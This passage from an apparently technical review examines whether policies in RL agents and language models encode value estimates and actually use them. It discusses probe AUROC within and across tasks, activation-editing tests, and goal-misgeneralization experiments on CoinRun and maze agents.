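$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}},$$

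where A_within is the AUROC for pairs from the same task, A_across is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but in benchmarks with hundreds of tasks or more it is often below 0.001. The usual pooled score then says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. Bulut scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers without reading them, using only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The scores had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that other researchers have reported for probes of hidden states.

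POISE's accuracy is consistent with this explanation, because Choi and colleagues trained and tested the probe on success rates for whole questions. This is not a flaw in the method, since a good baseline is an estimate of how hard the question is for the current policy.

Xu and colleagues mainly tested the value neurons before the model begins its answer. At that point the activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so a probe on these neurons can't distinguish the attempts either. The higher AUROC at the end of the answer could reflect how the attempt went, but Xu and colleagues sampled only one answer per question, so they couldn't separate this from the question's difficulty.

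### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used repeated attempts to measure the two kinds of information separately. The two models they studied, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They fitted linear probes to activations from several layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns of each attempt, and tested the probes on unseen tasks.

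Comparing only attempts at the same task gave an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn, in Qwen, was significantly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551. The same procedure worked perfectly on a feature that encoded the outcome, so a faulty procedure doesn't explain the weak results.

They also tried a baseline that used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. On Laguna, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best probe, which used 2,048 activations. Within tasks, the length baseline's AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. Length probably helps identify hard tasks, which may have longer descriptions or larger files, but not which attempts at a task will fail.

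These results don't rule out a small signal. The Laguna data were sufficient to reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not 0.53. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the early signal as weak, not absent. They also found that predictions from an agent's visible behaviour improved later in an attempt. For one set of agents, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after 2 turns to 0.653 after 20. They didn't probe hidden states beyond turn 10, so activations might also become more informative later.

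Bulut found a similar gap in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Choi and colleagues probed. After the first four tokens of the answer, a probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On 22 maths problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496, which stayed close to chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens.

A probe trained on many problems might mostly learn their difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training another probe. The new probe was still at chance after 4 tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. When Bulut examined each problem separately, the signal was concentrated in three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered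 without working through the problem. Part of the signal therefore reflects whether the model reasons at all.

Xu and colleagues offer stronger evidence that a model's activations can indicate how an attempt is going. They trained a second probe to predict the TD error of each paragraph, which is how much writing that paragraph changes the model's chance of success. To estimate this chance, they had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They call the neurons this probe relies on most "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward.

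Xu and colleagues then used the probe to guide the model's answers. At each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3 per cent of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random. All four continuations start from the same point, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement. The reported results are for the best layer, which may exaggerate the gain. Even so, the experiment suggests that activations contain some information about the quality of a reasoning step after the model has written it.

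### What a value loss might add

POISE shows that success rates on whole questions can be decoded from a language model trained without a value loss, so decoding them from a model trained with one doesn't show that the value loss put them there. Information about the current attempt is harder to find in models without a critic, so a value loss might make more difference to that information. A value head that predicts the final reward at every token has to account for mistakes made during the attempt.

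The direct test would train the same language model twice with a shared value head, once letting the value loss change the shared layers and once blocking it with a stop-gradient. The POISE experiments don't include this comparison. Their PPO critic is a separate network, so none of the methods trains the policy with a value loss. But POISE resembles the stop-gradient version. Replacing its probe with an ordinary linear value head, and letting that head's gradient reach the shared layers in one of two runs, would provide the comparison.

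Probes should compare attempts at the same question as well as attempts at different questions. If the value loss raised only the AUROC pooled across questions, it would mainly have added information about question difficulty. If it also raised the AUROC within questions, it would have made an attempt's progress easier to decode. Researchers would also need to probe the starting model to measure how much of each kind of information it already contained.

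The findings on language models might not apply to agents that learn a game from scratch. These agents haven't been trained on millions of documents that could teach them which tasks are hard, so they must get any value information from playing the game and from their training losses. For these agents, Garcin and colleagues' measurements of separate policy networks are more direct evidence that value information can appear without a value loss.

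## Interventions that test whether the policy uses value information

Testing whether a policy uses value information requires editing its activations and checking whether its actions change as predicted. The design of the edit matters. Xu and colleagues removed value neurons, but this did too much general damage to show whether the policy used value information.

### Three ways to edit activations

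Let z be a layer's activations in one state and z̄ their average over many states. Let u be a unit vector along which the layer seems to encode value. The state's reading, u·(z − z̄), measures how far its activations lie from the average in that direction.

A researcher can remove the direction by setting every state's reading to the average:

$$z' = z - \big(u\cdot(z-\bar z)\big)\,u.$$

If the policy relies on the reading, it should stop treating states with good and bad prospects differently.

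Adding a multiple of the direction u to z (z′ = z + αu) tests whether the effect has the right sign, as in the earlier example of raising the estimate in a maze with an exit.

The researcher can also swap readings between two states, A and B:

$$z'_A = z_A + \big(u\cdot(z_B-z_A)\big)\,u.$$

Adding a large number can push a layer's activations far outside their normal range, while a swap uses only a reading that the network produced in another state. Combining that reading with the rest of state A's activations may still produce an unusual pattern.

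After any of these edits, the network finishes its calculation from the edited activations.

Almost any large edit will change some actions, so researchers compare it with an edit of equal size in a random direction. But removing a random direction can be a much smaller edit than removing the value direction. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction accounts for 1/256 of the variance on average. If the value direction accounts for 10 per cent, removing it takes away about 26 times as much variance as removing a random direction. A fairer control subtracts a random direction scaled by the value reading, so that in each state the activations move as far as they do when the value direction is removed.

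### A control that keeps the information the same

A random-direction control can show that the choice of direction matters, but not that the direction carries the information the researcher has in mind. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used a control that comes closer to showing this. They studied an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained with PPO for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent searches mazes for cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region during training.

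About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely action at a fork where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Across 200 mazes, the action changed 40 per cent of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but only 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place.

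Both swaps replace the same channels with activations from a real maze, so most of the difference must come from the cheese's location. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the agent.

Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. So other parts of the network probably also encode the cheese's location, and removing these channels wouldn't remove all of that information.

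Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese as clearly as it could. Someone who had only tried adding it would have wrongly concluded that the policy ignores this information. An earlier blog post on the same experiments, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that random numbers of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent rather than making it avoid the cheese.

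These experiments show that the policy uses the cheese's location, which isn't itself a value estimate.

A successful edit may also work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* warns of this for a PPO agent that collects keys and a gem, where most of the successful edits to single channels needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The post puts more weight on an edit that stayed within the normal range by setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. This edit redirected the agent to the remaining region in every test.

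### Correct rankings and wrong choices

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed and edited action values in three language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B) acting as agents in two environments.

In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every free cell and obstacle found so far. Luo and colleagues define a move's value as the negative of the shortest distance to the goal after the move, treating unexplored cells as free. A linear probe predicts the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt.

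The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches an instruction and receives a reward from 0 to 1. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, Luo and colleagues had the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards. They then used a linear probe to compare the activations for two products and predict which click had the higher value.

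The probes ranked the actions correctly when the model chose a worse one in 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of grid states, depending on the model, and in 39.8 to 43.9 per cent of shop states. The model was right and the probe wrong in only 0.1 to 1.8 per cent of grid states and 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of shop states. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

They then tried to make the models act on the rankings. One method made the smallest edit that would change the probe's output by the desired amount or, in the shop, a closely related edit. This had little effect in any layer.

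The other method, natural value transport, learns how activations normally change when action values change. For the grid, Luo and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They fitted a linear map from the change in the probe's four predicted distances to the change in the activations. For the shop, they used differences between products. Adding the map's predicted changes to the activations shifted the models towards the action the probe favoured, most consistently in late layers. Random edits of the same size and edits from a scrambled version of the map didn't do this consistently.

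Finally, they used the probe to choose which action to favour, and natural value transport to steer the model towards it throughout whole episodes. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 new grids rose from 14 to 30 per cent. In the shop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

### Does the model rank the actions, or does the probe?

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their actions but don't reliably use it. The results show that the activations contain enough information to rank the actions, but they are weaker evidence that the models themselves compute the ranking.

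The probe alone was right in more states than the policy alone, but this imbalance adds little evidence. The difference between the two shares of states always equals the probe's accuracy minus the policy's. In the grid, the probes were right about 98 per cent of the time or more, so the imbalance shows only that they were much more accurate than the models.

The probes were also trained on the correct answers, which could be worked out from the prompt alone. Suppose a layer has one feature for "the goal is to the right" and another for "the cell to the right is blocked". A probe can learn to add the first and subtract twice the second, which gives a sensible score for moving right. The model itself may never combine the two features, in which case the probe would produce a ranking that the model doesn't compute.

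Luo and colleagues did find that another set of linear probes correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of the grid's cells as free, blocked or unexplored.

Their main argument against a simple explanation is that the value probes also worked when the agent had to take a detour. In these states, a baseline that measures grid distance and ignores obstacles gives the wrong ranking. But this baseline lacks information that the probe has. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of linear probe to the agent's position, the goal and the known map, and perhaps to features for blocked neighbouring cells. If the original probe still did better, more of its success could be attributed to the model's processing. A linear probe can't search for routes by itself, so the model must do some useful processing, but a 5 by 5 grid could require fairly little.

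The grid target also isn't an action value in the usual sense, because it assumes that the agent takes the shortest known route after its move. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only about 13 per cent of episodes and often went back and forth between the same cells, so a move that shortens the route may barely improve its expected reward. The shop target avoids this problem because it uses the model's own continuations. However, its only baseline counts the words shared by the product and the instruction, so the probe may be detecting how well the product matches the instruction rather than a prediction of reward.

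### Why steering along a probe's direction can fail

The models may still use value information even though the probe-based edit failed, because the direction that best predicts a quantity from the activations can differ from the direction in which the activations move when that quantity changes.

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v is value and n is something unrelated. The probe h₁ − h₂ recovers v exactly because n cancels. If v rises by 1, only h₁ changes. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to h₁ and subtracts 0.5 from h₂. A policy that depends only on h₁ + h₂ therefore responds to a real change in v but not to this edit.

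Natural value transport would instead raise h₁, as a real change does. This makes it a better test, but its edits can carry information other than value. In the grid, the activations change because a cell in the prompt changes from free to blocked, so an edit meant to lower the value of going right may make the network behave as if there were an obstacle on the right. The agent would then avoid that side whether or not it estimates values. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the cell may alter more than value information.

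An experimenter could test whether an edit acts on value or only on information about obstacles by making a move worse in several ways, such as moving the goal, blocking a distant cell or adding a penalty to the move. If an edit learned from obstacles also had the right effect on choices that depend on penalties, it would be more likely to act on value.

The improved scores are also hard to interpret. The probe chose which action to favour, and it had learned from the correct answers, so steering gave the model outside guidance. Luo and colleagues compared steering with random edits when measuring the models' preferences, but not when measuring success over whole episodes. Qwen2.5-7B got stuck in loops on 85 per cent of the test grids, and a random edit might have freed it from some of them. In the grid, the program also replaced moves off the board or into known obstacles with the probe's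 best valid move. If only the steered runs had this correction, some of the improvement came from the probe choosing moves directly.

### Editing the state of a hidden automaton

Allchin's experiments with binary digits allow a more exact test, because the hidden state is known at every step. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol. Allchin probes the policy for the state, edits the activations along the direction the probe found, and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one that follows from the automaton's rules. As a control, Allchin makes a random edit of the same size.

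In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss to encode the state, the edit produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random edits. These policies evidently use the information the probe decodes.

Allchin tested policies from five training runs that used only reward, on a task where the digits must end in 101. The state was easy to decode, but the edit produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. The edit clearly did better than random edits in three runs and no better in two. Policies with the same kind of network, trained on the same task, can therefore differ in whether they respond to a decodable state.

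The negative results are less surprising because a perfect policy for this task doesn't have to depend on the state, even though the state and the remaining steps determine its chance of success. The agent sees how many digits remain, so it only has to choose 1, 0 and 1 on whichever of the last three steps it controls. A better test would use a task like divisibility by five, where the right digit depends on the current remainder.

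The edit is informative only if the probe has found the state, and often there was little to find. Allchin trained policies on 153 randomly generated automata. For 106 of them, the probe achieved less than half of the possible gain over guessing, although the same type of network could learn the state when trained on it directly. Most of these were permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. The agent then has to track the whole history, while random later symbols hide the effect of its early choices on the reward.

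In a preliminary experiment, a language model contained decodable information that didn't help its policy. Allchin trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on a task that required tracking a number's remainder when divided by seven. In one run, the reward collapsed to 6 per cent of the best achievable, but a probe still identified the remainder with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for guessing. The model could already encode the remainder before PPO training.

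### When the policy and the critic disagree about the goal

An experimenter can also change the environment so that the policy and the critic should respond differently. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun agents whose policy and value heads share a torso.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced this behaviour and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

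The critic had also learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the agent chose actions to reach the states its critic rates most highly, it should have stopped at the wall or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall.

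This is good evidence that a policy can pursue something other than what its critic rates highly, even with a shared torso. In training, moving right always led to the wall and the coin, so nothing required the two heads to be consistent beyond that point. But the experiment doesn't show that the policy ignores all value features, since the policy head might use them for other decisions, such as when to jump. Using a state value to turn back would also require the agent to predict which states its actions lead to, and PPO doesn't train it to do that.

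In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent trained with cheese in the top-right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The experiments examined only the policy, so they don't establish whether the critic also assigned a higher value to the corner. The forks that Mini and colleagues used would be a good place to check. At each fork, a researcher could place the agent one step along each path to get the two value estimates, then see whether the policy favors the path with the higher one.

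### Removing the value direction from a shared torso

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which is to remove the value head's direction from an actor-critic agent's shared layers. In one of the closest experiments, *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) removed action-related directions from a maze agent and found that the agent could still solve mazes with only the most important one. In another, *How Do You Act?* (2020) removed groups of units from policy networks, but did not select them for value information.

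The test is simple if both heads are linear. The value head computes V = w·z + b from the last shared layer's activations z, so the direction to remove is u = w/‖w‖. After this direction is removed, the value head outputs its average estimate, V̄, in every state. A trained PPO agent doesn't use this output to act, so any change in its behaviour must come from the change in the policy head's input.

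If p_a is the policy head's weight vector for action a, the removal changes the agent's preference between two actions by

$$\Delta(\ell_a-\ell_b) = -\,\big[(p_a-p_b)\cdot u\big]\,\frac{V-\bar V}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where ℓ_a and ℓ_b are the actions' logits.

Suppose the value estimate is 2 above average, ‖w‖ is 1, and the weight on the direction is 0.3 higher for going right than for going left. Removing the direction lowers the preference for going right by 0.6. If the agent previously went right with probability 0.60, that probability falls to 0.45.

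The weights therefore show how the removal will change the actions in any recorded state. However, two random directions in a 256-unit layer typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.06, so some overlap would occur by chance. The researcher should compare the change in actions with the changes from many random edits of equal size.

The experiment should measure actions and return separately. To measure the change in actions, the researcher would run the edited agent on states recorded from the original agent, so that both versions face the same situations. To measure the change in return, the edited agent would have to play whole episodes, on training levels and on new ones.

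| Result, compared with random edits | Most direct interpretation |
|---|---|
| Actions and return stay the same | The policy doesn't rely on this direction |
| Actions change and return falls | The policy relies on some information in this direction |
| Actions change but return stays the same | The changes occur where the choice matters little |
| Actions change and return rises | The direction was interfering with the policy |

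The last result is possible even in a well-trained agent. In the earlier two-unit example, removing the enlarged distance feature would correct both of the policy's wrong choices.

A fall in return after removing the value direction wouldn't show that the policy had used the value estimate, because the direction may also carry other information. Suppose that enemies lower the value estimate, and that the policy must detect an enemy to know when to jump. Removing the value direction could also remove part of the enemy signal. The agent would then stop jumping and die more often, even though the policy had never used the value estimate.

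Swapping value readings between states can help to separate these explanations. The researcher could take a low value reading from a state where the goal is far away and put it into a state with a nearby goal and no enemies. If the agent jumps, the policy is treating the direction as a sign of an enemy. In the maze with an exit that gives a reward of 5, a policy that uses the direction as an estimate of success should instead leave.

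If removing the value head's direction doesn't change the policy's actions, the policy may still use value information from another direction. In the two-unit layer with h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, the value head reads h₁ − h₂. Removing this direction leaves both units equal to v/2 + n. A policy that reads h₁ + h₂ gets v + 2n before and after, so its actions stay the same even though they depend on value. The researcher should therefore fit a new probe after the removal. If the probe can still predict value, the test has only ruled out that the policy uses the removed direction. Removing more directions until value is no longer decodable would be more thorough, but each removal also takes away more of the layer's other information.

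Value information can also reach the policy without passing through the edited direction if the heads branch off at an earlier layer, or if the policy head has hidden layers that extract it from a nonlinear pattern. For these networks, the researcher would need to edit several layers and use nonlinear probes.

To test whether value training caused the policy to depend on the direction, the researcher could train a second version of the agent with a stop-gradient that keeps the value loss from changing the shared torso. Its value head would still learn a direction to remove. If removing each version's direction changed behaviour equally in both, the value loss would be an unlikely cause. A larger effect in the version without the stop-gradient would suggest that value training had added or strengthened features that the policy came to use. Each version would need several training runs, since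 Allchin's five reward-only policies differed so much on a single task.
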